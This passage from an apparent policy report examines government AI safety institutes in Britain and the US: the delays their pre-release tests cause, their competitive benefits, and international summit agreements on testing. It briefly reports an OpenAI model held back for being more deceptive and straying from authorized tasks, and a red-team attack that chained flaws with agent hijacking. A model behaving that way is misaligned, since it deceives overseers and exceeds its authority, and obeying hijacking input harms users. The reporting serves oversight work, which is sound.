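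The same report described a wider change that July. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration would now decide which partners could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One of them said future rollouts would need explicit approval through Gold Eagle, a new White House program for finding and fixing software flaws. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts these accounts with the White House's description of the process as voluntary. If the sources are right, the White House is placing a heavier burden on developers than a week of tests does.

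The developers imposed the other two delays on themselves. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited weeks for a model that behaved better.

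On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At 14 points a year, six weeks would amount to 1.6 points. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, which helps explain why the estimate is so small. The forecast concerns training, so it doesn't apply directly to a delayed release, where customers do have to wait, but it suggests that a day of delay isn't always a day of lost progress.

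### What the averages hide

The only institute tests whose lengths have been published were of models from Anthropic, which has large safety teams of its own. A start-up with 30 engineers that lent ten of them to an institute for two weeks would lose a third of its engineers for that time. The blogger stephenvantran (2026) argues that the five large companies with voluntary agreements can also negotiate the timetable, while smaller developers of open-weight models have no say in it.

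A capability threshold that covered only models near the frontier would exempt most of these companies. In July 2026, for example, the best model from Thinking Machines, a young American developer, scored about 12 points below Fable 5 on the index, which put it about ten months behind. The rule would be harder on a small company that caught up, because it would take on the burden of testing just as it began to compete with OpenAI.

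For open-weight models, when a test happens matters more than how long it takes. If testers find a jailbreak in Fable 5 a week after launch, Anthropic can change the filters on its own servers. A developer that has published its weights can't recall them, and anyone can remove the safeguards. This is the strongest argument for finishing a test before release, even if it delays the release by some days. The developer bears that delay, though, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

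A compulsory test could also create a queue. carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks" and feared "a bloated bureaucracy". Short tests don't guarantee short waits. In a standard queueing model, where one team spends *T* days on each model and models arrive at random, the average wait before a test starts is

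*uT* / (2(1 − *u*)),

where *u* is the share of the time that the team is busy. If each test takes 8 days and 20 models arrive in a year, the team is busy 44% of the time and the average wait is about three days. With 40 models it is busy 88% of the time, and the wait rises to 28 days. Twice as many models mean a wait nine times as long.

Real releases also tend to bunch together. On 8 and 9 July 2026, OpenAI, Meta and xAI released five models. A single team that spent eight days testing each would have started on the last one 32 days after starting on the first. More teams would shorten the queue, as would exempting the smaller versions of a model. About 35 American models in the index came out between January and mid-August, but many were small or cheap versions that an institute could skip.

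### What medicines show about delay

Drug regulation shows how requiring approval before release can reduce the number of new products. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. Economists still disagree about how much of that fall the law caused, and some of the drugs it kept off the market would have been useless.

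A 1992 change at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers better evidence on the effect of delay alone. Companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would decide. Approval times fell sharply. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe was 56,000. So a slow review can do serious harm even when the tests are worth having, and more staff with firm deadlines can reduce that harm.

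The comparison with drug approval fails in several ways. Drugs spend most of the time before sale in clinical trials that last years, whereas the institutes have tested models in days. A frontier model may hold the top score for only six weeks, while a patent can protect a drug's sales for years, so an AI developer loses a larger share of its advantage with each day of delay. Foreign drug makers must pass the same American review to sell to American patients, but a Chinese developer can put its model's weights online without asking the US center. A model that is good at hacking can also harm people who have never used it, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it.

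## Can a safety institute help a country compete?

A safety institute can probably help a country compete, though most of the benefits are hard to measure. The institutes' tests have taken developers only days so far, so even a modest gain could be worth the time. Most clearly, institutes find security flaws, which companies then fix. Supporters also expect tests to speed the adoption of AI, guide buyers and shape international standards, but the evidence for these benefits is much weaker. The large sums people quote for Britain's AI assurance industry are almost no guide to what UK AISI has contributed.

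### Finding flaws early

An institute can attack a product with skills or secret knowledge that the company lacks, and privately tell the company about any flaws it finds. If the company fixes a flaw before criminals find it, the company avoids a breach, and perhaps an emergency shutdown and the loss of customers.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) gives the most detailed example. In July 2025 specialists from the US center attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. They found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless, but they then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, and the combined attack worked about half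 the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. The British testers could try prototypes of the safeguards and read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and it responded by changing product settings, retraining filters and correcting how it enforced its rules. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

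This account is specific, but it comes from a company with an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details, so it doesn't confirm them independently. OpenAI's wider testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours and might have turned up some of the same weaknesses. The center had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version, so customers already had the product when the center found the flaws.

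Even so, a test can save more time than it takes without preventing many disasters. Claude Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026. A test that delays a launch by one day saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a 19-day shutdown by more than 1/19, or about five percentage points. But testing doesn't rule out a shutdown, since Fable had gone through British and American tests before the government's order.

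It is less obvious which country gains. When UK AISI repairs an OpenAI product, British taxpayers help an American company, and its customers everywhere get the safer version. Britain benefits mainly as a user of AI. The United States has a stronger claim to a competitive benefit because most of the developers are American. Buyers may avoid Chinese models after reading the US center's published reports on them, but Chinese developers can also use those reports to see what to fix.

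### Does outside testing raise trust?

Supporters argue that people hold back from AI because they can't judge whether it is safe. If a safety institute with no product to sell tests it and the public learns the results, they expect cautious organizations to adopt it sooner. Domestic developers would then gain customers, and the wider economy would become more productive.

Surveys support the first part of this. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), questioned more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurance mechanisms, such as independent review or certification. But saying yes to such a question is easy and doesn't show that anyone would change what they use.

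An experiment by Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), comes closer. Its 302 participants reported more trust in AI systems that carried a certification label, and more willingness to use them. The effect was larger where the stakes were high. This is decent evidence that a label can change attitudes, but the study measured intentions, and its label did not come from a government test of a frontier model.

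DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) describes focus groups that the British government held with 35 members of the public. Participants often preferred shortcuts, such as a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation or a quality mark, to a detailed account of how a system was checked. They also distrusted assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make. That distrust favors a public tester, but a sample of 35 people is too small to show how common these views are.

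Business leaders may not understand an institute's work either. In a survey of 1,347 of them for the same publication, 94% were familiar with performance testing but only 35% with red-teaming, one of UK AISI's main methods. Hundreds of millions of people started using ChatGPT without waiting for government approval, so distrust can't be the main obstacle to consumer use. Distrust is more likely to matter in hospitals, banks and government departments, where someone is accountable for a bad purchase.

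### What buyers can learn from a test

A safety test helps a buyer choose between products if it covers the products on sale and the published results include each product's name and the weaknesses that matter for the buyer's purpose. Sellers then have a reason to do better on the test, and a country whose developers do well can win business abroad.

The institutes' output only partly fits this description. Raconteur, a British business magazine, counted two detailed evaluations from UK AISI, along with results on 22 models that the institute did not name. Testers had broken the safeguards of all 22. A buyer could learn from this not to trust any model blindly, but not which model to choose. UK AISI has since named more models, while the American center's public reports are mostly about Chinese ones. Budd, the Republican senator who asked the White House to let the center publish, argued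 that its research also helps the private companies and researchers who build benchmarks.

The center may give federal agencies more practical help. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI tools. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will develop methods for judging performance and security in an agency's real work, before and after purchase. Such methods would suit a buyer better than a general score, but the announcement described only plans.

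### A mark of inspection for banks

Private buyers may start to rely on government tests that weren't designed for them. *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks*, an August 2026 article from the payments news site PYMNTS, suggested that banks might treat the new American cyber assessments as "a seal of inspection". Banks already ask technology suppliers for security reviews and compliance certificates, so they could ask for federal test results too.

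In PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, Kumesh Aroomoogan, the founder of ZeroDrift, predicted that once one bank asked whether a model had been through federal testing, the question would appear in "every vendor security questionnaire after that". That seems plausible, because a purchasing officer risks little by adding a question and could take the blame for leaving it out. But Aroomoogan sees a business opportunity in AI compliance, and the article, which is the outlet's own analysis, quotes no bank.

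A bank could take a government test as a sign that a model is safe, when the model may have been tested because it is dangerous. The June executive order reserves government review for models that are good at hacking, and the review doesn't end in a pass. Britain's institute likewise said at its founding that it would not certify systems as safe. Even a reassuring result would apply only to the version the government examined, and it couldn't show what the model would do once a bank connected it to customer accounts. PYMNTS sensibly advises banks to ask what the testers found, whether the commercial version is the one they tested, and whether a major upgrade leads to another review.

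Voluntary seals have misled people before. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, and sites with something to hide had the most to gain from a seal. An institute's technical testing is far more demanding, but a developer could similarly mislead people by advertising that a model "has undergone federal testing", regardless of what the testers found.

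Such a mark could also distort competition. White House officials told companies in August that the framework would not cover open-weight models, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS cites. If banks required a federal test, they would exclude every open-weight model, American or Chinese, however secure it was. Companies with closed models would benefit without having improved them.

A published standard would avoid some of these problems because any supplier could try to meet it. PYMNTS's *NIST Push Could Give Banks a Common Test for AI Vendors* (2026) reports that a federal standards effort could set out what evidence banks should ask for before they approve a product. A small supplier could then prepare one set of documents for many customers.

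### Britain's assurance industry

The economic case for UK AISI often rests on AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and telling customers how far they can rely on them. An institute could help this industry by giving it free tools, training specialists and showing customers why testing matters. Assurance companies could then sell their services abroad.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the ecosystem that grew up around UK AISI and the Bletchley Park summit with about 12,500 jobs and over £1 billion in yearly economic value. Both numbers come from a November 2024 DSIT estimate that 524 firms employed 12,572 people in AI assurance and produced £1.01 billion in gross value added, roughly the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce it. But DSIT did not attribute any of this to the institute, which was then a year old.

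The mix of firms in the industry also makes it unlikely that UK AISI created much of it. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialized in assurance, and they accounted for £360 million of the value. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 firms with several lines of business, and 33 companies that check the AI they use. The specialists' main customers included banks and drug companies, which had reasons to check their software long before the institute opened. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described the institute's scope as narrower than assurance because the institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI.

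The roadmap forecasts a market of £18.8 billion by 2035, and only if the country overcomes barriers to adopting AI, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite it for nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Their date matches a different forecast of over £18 billion by 2030, from a paper that the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, helped publish. The table shows the growth each forecast would require from £1.01 billion in 2024, assuming all three measure the same thing.

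| Source | Forecast | Growth needed each year | Value in 2030 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2024 | £6.53 billion by 2035 | About 18% | £2.8 billion |
| UK government, 2025 | £18.8 billion by 2035 | About 30% | £5.0 billion |
| Social Market Foundation | Over £18 billion by 2030 | About 62% | Over £18 billion |

On the official forecasts, the industry would be worth roughly £3 billion to £5 billion in 2030. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that the lower forecast assumes the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. Most of those years came before the institute existed, so the forecast can't show what the institute adds. In June 2026 the trade association techUK was still using the 2024 estimate of the market's size.

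A large assurance industry also has costs. Companies pay for its services and benefit only if the checks prevent losses or win customers. The UK government admits that the quality of these services is unclear, and cites a finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. UK AISI could help, since its free Inspect software gives new firms a tested method, but nobody has estimated how much this contribution would be worth.

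### Standards, contacts and expertise

Setting a standard can give a country's companies a head start. If other countries adopt a test that its institute designed, companies whose engineers already know the test have less to change, and foreign customers may accept the results of tests done at home. The US center's official duties include helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, according to NIST. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect British firms to gain from hiring people who trained on Inspect and from working with the team that develops it.

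There is some evidence that other governments listen. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists practices for automated testing that the network of institutes agreed on. But a shared method helps every country that uses it, and a Chinese developer can download Inspect as easily as a British one. Standards can also become a burden. Getting a security product certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took an average of six months to a year, according to a 2021 survey that the UK government cites, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

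A single contact in government should save companies time, since one agreement and one round of tests can serve several agencies. The US center is meant to be that contact. NIST (2026) said in May that evaluators from across government could take part in the center's tests and give feedback through a joint task force. But some officials thought the June executive order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo. And when Anthropic needed the export controls on Mythos and Fable lifted, it was the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff who pressed the Commerce Department, Transformer reports, so a company in that position needs several contacts in government.

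Skilled staff may be the most lasting benefit. Officials who understand the technology can write narrower rules, buy better products and tell a serious warning from a sales pitch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has drawn specialists into government at lower salaries than companies offer, and Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of Washington's strongest technical talent. These judgments rest on reputation. Institutes do take engineers from industry, but the loss is small, with a little over 100 technical staff in Britain and far fewer in the United States. The bigger risk is that governments hire experts and then ignore them, as the White House largely did over Mythos and Fable.

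### Promoting an industry while judging it

An institute that exists partly to help an industry, however, has a reason to play down that industry's faults. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the US center out of the Commerce Department because the department's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety testing. The center's own duties contain the same conflict, since it must compare American models with foreign ones while promoting American standards and opposing foreign rules.

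American nuclear power shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the commission updated an earlier study of reactor accidents and found that the worst case could be much more destructive than first estimated. The commission did not publish the work, which became public only in 1973. The next year Congress abolished the commission and split its work between a new safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a separate agency for development.

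Separation helped less than its supporters hoped. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and kept their old habits.

An institute can't approve a model the way the nuclear commission could license a reactor, so a lenient institute does less direct harm. But an institute depends more on its reputation, because its tests help domestic companies abroad only if foreign customers believe it would have reported a bad result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an "honest broker" because UK AISI belongs to neither AI superpower. The US center will find it harder to persuade a buyer in Brazil or India that its comparison of American and Chinese models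 is neutral while its official duties include seeking American dominance. Congress could remove part of the problem by moving the center's trade and promotion duties to another Commerce Department office, so that the center does only the measuring.

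## What have international summits agreed about the institutes?

Buyers in Brazil or India would have less reason to doubt an American or British test if their own governments had helped agree on the method. Governments have discussed AI at four summits since 2023. They made fairly specific promises about testing and the institutes at the first two and almost none at the last two, and none of what they agreed on these subjects is legally binding. The practical work has moved to the International Network, whose ten members have agreed on how to run certain tests but not on accepting each other's results.

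| Summit | Who agreed | What they agreed on testing and institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (declaration); 10 countries, the EU and ten companies (testing statement) | Outside tests before and after deployment |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); 16 companies | Support for new institutes, a plan for a network, company safety frameworks |
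| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU, without the United States and Britain | A mention of the earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, in one official list | Nothing on institutes or tests before release |

### Bletchley Park: testing before and after release

The Bletchley summit produced two texts that are easy to confuse. One is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. In it, the EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet partly through testing. The governments also resolved to develop "relevant public sector capability" but did not mention safety institutes.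 New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

The promises on testing are in a separate statement from the summit's second day, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Only ten countries and the EU took part, and China was not among them. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The governments and companies accepted that tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The governments planned to invest in their own testers, work toward shared methods, and share results with other countries where a model would be used. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving companies alone to decide whether their models were safe.

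TechMarketView's *AI Safety Summit concludes but was it a success* (2023), an industry analyst's note, called the general agreement that AI has risks "rather underwhelming". It found the testing agreement more encouraging, but noted that companies had no legal duty to honour it. This caution was justified, since most of the leading companies were slow to give the British institute early access. The institute did meet the statement's milestone of being ready to assess the models of 2024.

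The statement also left open which government should test a model first. It called for each government to ensure that outsiders tested the models "developed within their countries", but added that this didn't affect other governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model was deployed. An American official could cite the first part to justify an American review before any foreign one, and a British official could cite the second part to object. Nobody had to settle the question until September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold back new models from UK AISI.

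### Seoul: institutes and company promises

Governments went furthest on institutes at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. The ten countries behind the Bletchley testing statement, and the EU, agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which supported efforts to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". This wording accommodated the EU, whose AI Office is a supervisory body, and countries that preferred a research program.

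In an annex on cooperation between the institutes, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They listed steps the members "may" take, such as building tests together, sharing information about models and monitoring incidents. The UK government told the public that countries would align their work on research, standards and testing.

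A larger group of ministers met on the second day. The signatories of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database) included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not China. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these countries wanted to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit set no common thresholds for such risks.

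The companies' promises in Seoul were more precise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, names 16 companies. Most of the leading American developers signed, along with Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. Each company promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework with thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risk below its threshold.

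The commitments gave the institutes a smaller role than this strong language might suggest. Companies would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as tests by private evaluators, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the United States, so their home government is the American one. For these companies, UK AISI is one of the "other bodies", and on a strict reading American officials decide whether its tests are appropriate. The White House's request in September 2026 was consistent with this wording, though the White House isn't known to have relied on it.

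Not all the companies kept their promise. METR counted 12 companies with a published safety framework in March 2025. Two of them, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, were not among the original 16 signatories, so by that count at least six of the original signatories had missed the deadline. Companies continued to sign, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

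### Paris: two refusals

France called its summit the AI Action Summit and gave it a wider agenda, in which safety no longer had a topic of its own. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

About 60 countries, including China and India, backed the resulting statement. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but also open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. On testing, they praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The European Commission had told EU governments that the text would be a "non-binding instrument", the EU's term for a political agreement that creates no legal duties.

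The United States and Britain did not sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the American government gave no immediate reason. The likeliest reason is its opposition to strict regulation, which JD Vance warned against in his speech at the summit. The statement's emphasis on inclusion and sustainability also conflicted with the priorities of an administration that was removing both from its own policies.

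A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that Britain would only join initiatives "in the UK's national interest". The government then said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. If that was the real reason, Britain and the United States stayed out for nearly opposite reasons, since Britain wanted more on security and the United States wanted less governance. Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, but the government denied it.

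The British explanation is at least consistent with Britain's other actions. Britain backed initiatives on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it had no general objection to the French agenda. Three days later, it renamed its institute to include the word "security". But a government that cared mainly about testing for security risks had little to lose by signing, because nothing in the statement hindered such tests.

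### New Delhi: everyone signs

A year later, both countries signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as did China, Russia and Iran. The copy published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, the EU and IFAD, a United Nations fund for rural development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 endorsers, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* more than 90, probably because some joined later.

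A text that all these governments could accept was bound to commit them to little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". The signatories recognized the importance of "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, without mentioning government tests. The closest item to the institutes' work is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use. The signatories recognized its development but did not promise to contribute to it.

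In a little over two years, the summits' themes moved from safety to action and then to impact and growth. The choice of hosts partly explains this shift. France wanted to attract investment, and President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of it. India spoke for countries that mostly use AI made elsewhere and are more immediately worried about the cost of computing power. Few of the 87 countries have a company that could build a frontier model, so a promise to test such models before release would have meant little to most of them.

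American politics explains another part, because a text about safety would have been harder for the Trump administration to sign. Yet the wording of summit declarations is a poor guide to what the institutes were doing. Although governments had stopped making public promises about testing, the UK and the US, which did most of it, carried on. Between the Paris summit and mid-2026, UK AISI received a multi-year budget and the US center signed agreements with three more developers.

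### How the International Network tests together

The network announced in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump's election victory. The American departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting, and the American institute became the network's first chair. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Seoul text but take part only through the EU. Brazil and India are not members, so their governments have had no direct say in the network's methods.

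At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The members also agreed on principles for assessing risk, including that others should be able to repeat an assessment. More usefully, they presented a first joint test, which they ran to find out how hard it is to test together.

Specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led that test, according to the American government's fact sheet on the launch. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so they needed no special access. The tasks covered general academic knowledge, answers in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, which means adding things that are not in a text the model was given. The testers found that small differences in method could change the results. For example, one institute might phrase a question differently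 or give the model more attempts. Two governments could therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

Singapore led the second exercise, which the members ran in time for the Paris summit. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes it. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both a language model and human reviewers judged the answers.

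The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the automated judge. A tester who relied only on that judge could therefore miss a weakness in the languages where human reviewers are hardest to find. This is the best argument so far for joint testing, because no single institute is likely to employ fluent speakers of all ten languages.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The members used tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in problems with the method than in the scores. That was sensible for a new kind of test, but the exercise therefore provides little evidence about how dangerous any agent was.

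The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises include every member except the United States. The American institute was changing its leadership, name and duties in those months, which may explain the omission. None of the three exercises appears to have involved an unreleased model.

### A name without "safety" or "institutes"

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirms that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the removal of "safety". The new name also omits "institutes" and describes the members' work without stating its purpose.

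Officially, the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes, two of the network's most important members, had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the old name no longer fitted them. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same meeting.

A neutral name also suits members that want different things. British officials talk about trust, which they expect to speed the adoption of AI. The American description is more combative. In February 2026, NIST said the US center takes part to encourage practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and the center promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network. Despite these different aims, statisticians from both countries can agree on technical matters such as how to report a margin of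 error.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed in San Diego. They agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. They also agreed that testers should consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures, a lesson from the second exercise. They did not agree on how much testers should publish, or on how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

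In July 2026 the institutes met in Seoul and completed their first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant mainly for private evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends avoiding "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer separate them, and comparing the automated grader's marks with human judgments on a sample of answers.

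The guidance addresses the problem from the first exercise. Testers should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they may sometimes ask the questions differently. They need to give all the models the same prompt to find out which handles it best, but may need a different prompt for each model to find out the most it can do, since a badly suited prompt would hide its abilities.

The guidance leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, expert assessment, and tests of a model's typical behavior. It covers agents only briefly and doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. These are the hardest and most important parts of UK AISI's pre-release work. The members reasonably started with the part that was easiest to agree on, but developers don't yet have a common international method for the tests that matter most to a launch.

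The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how some members of the network have taken on the open questions one at a time. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone make a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's INESIA advised testers with little money to run quick tests first and look deeper only where they find a signal. The network plans to take up agents next.

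### Has joint work reduced duplication?

At international meetings, governments have answered the claim that testing harms competitiveness in two ways. They have argued that shared methods save developers from going through a different test in every country, and that no country falls behind by testing if its partners test too. The official texts only loosely support these arguments. In Seoul, leaders promised to encourage "interoperability in our technical methodologies" and to coordinate their efforts "to maximise efficiency". Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's interim director, argued in December 2025 that because companies build and deploy AI globally, "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too".

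None of these texts commits a government to accept a test done in another country, so a developer that has satisfied the British testers may still face the same questions from the American ones. In June 2024 a single British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet served both institutes, but since then both have run their own tests on several of the same models. On this evidence, joint work has made results easier to compare but has not clearly reduced the number of tests.

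There was also little duplication to remove. Of the ten members, only the American and British institutes regularly test unreleased models from the leading companies. When both test in the same week, dropping one test would save the developer some staff time but might not bring the launch forward. The saving would be larger if more governments wanted their own tests. Five week-long tests in a row would delay a launch by five weeks, while one shared test would take one week.

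Some repeated testing is also worth keeping, because the first joint exercise showed that a score can depend on the tester's choices. A second team with a different approach may notice a skill that the first one missed. A sensible approach would be to share the routine benchmarks and divide up the specialist tests. The two institutes did roughly this with their 2024 tests, which they described as complementary.

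The claim that nobody falls behind is weaker still. China, the country that American critics of the institutes worry about, is not a member. Membership also doesn't oblige anyone to test anything, so it can't ensure that the burden is equal. The White House's request of September 2026 showed that cooperation among the members has limits too.

### Geneva, Manchester and a possible compact

The next summit in the series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as the government's delegate. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

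Britain has put more of its effort into the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prime minister wants Britain to use the position to act as an honest broker for a global agreement. The leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), five months after the Geneva summit. In October, Narayan justified seeking an international agreement by arguing that companies now distribute capable models so openly that no country can protect itself alone.

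The G20 has a clear advantage over the International Network because both the United States and China belong to it. But its leaders normally agree on texts by consensus, so either country could block or weaken a promise it disliked. The New Delhi declaration is an example of what both countries have agreed to say about AI.

Burnham promised his proposed agreement, the "Manchester Compact on AI", in his speech at the Lord Mayor's Banquet on 16 November 2026. He returned to the subject on 30 November before a committee of senior members of Parliament, and began by telling them that attackers had used AI tools against the welfare department's computer systems three days earlier (House of Commons Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published that afternoon, he urged countries to agree that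 people must always keep control of AI systems.

The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The safety checks could give the institutes their first important role in a leaders' agreement since Seoul. But if the compact allows developers to choose their own auditors, governments could sign it without giving an institute anything to do.

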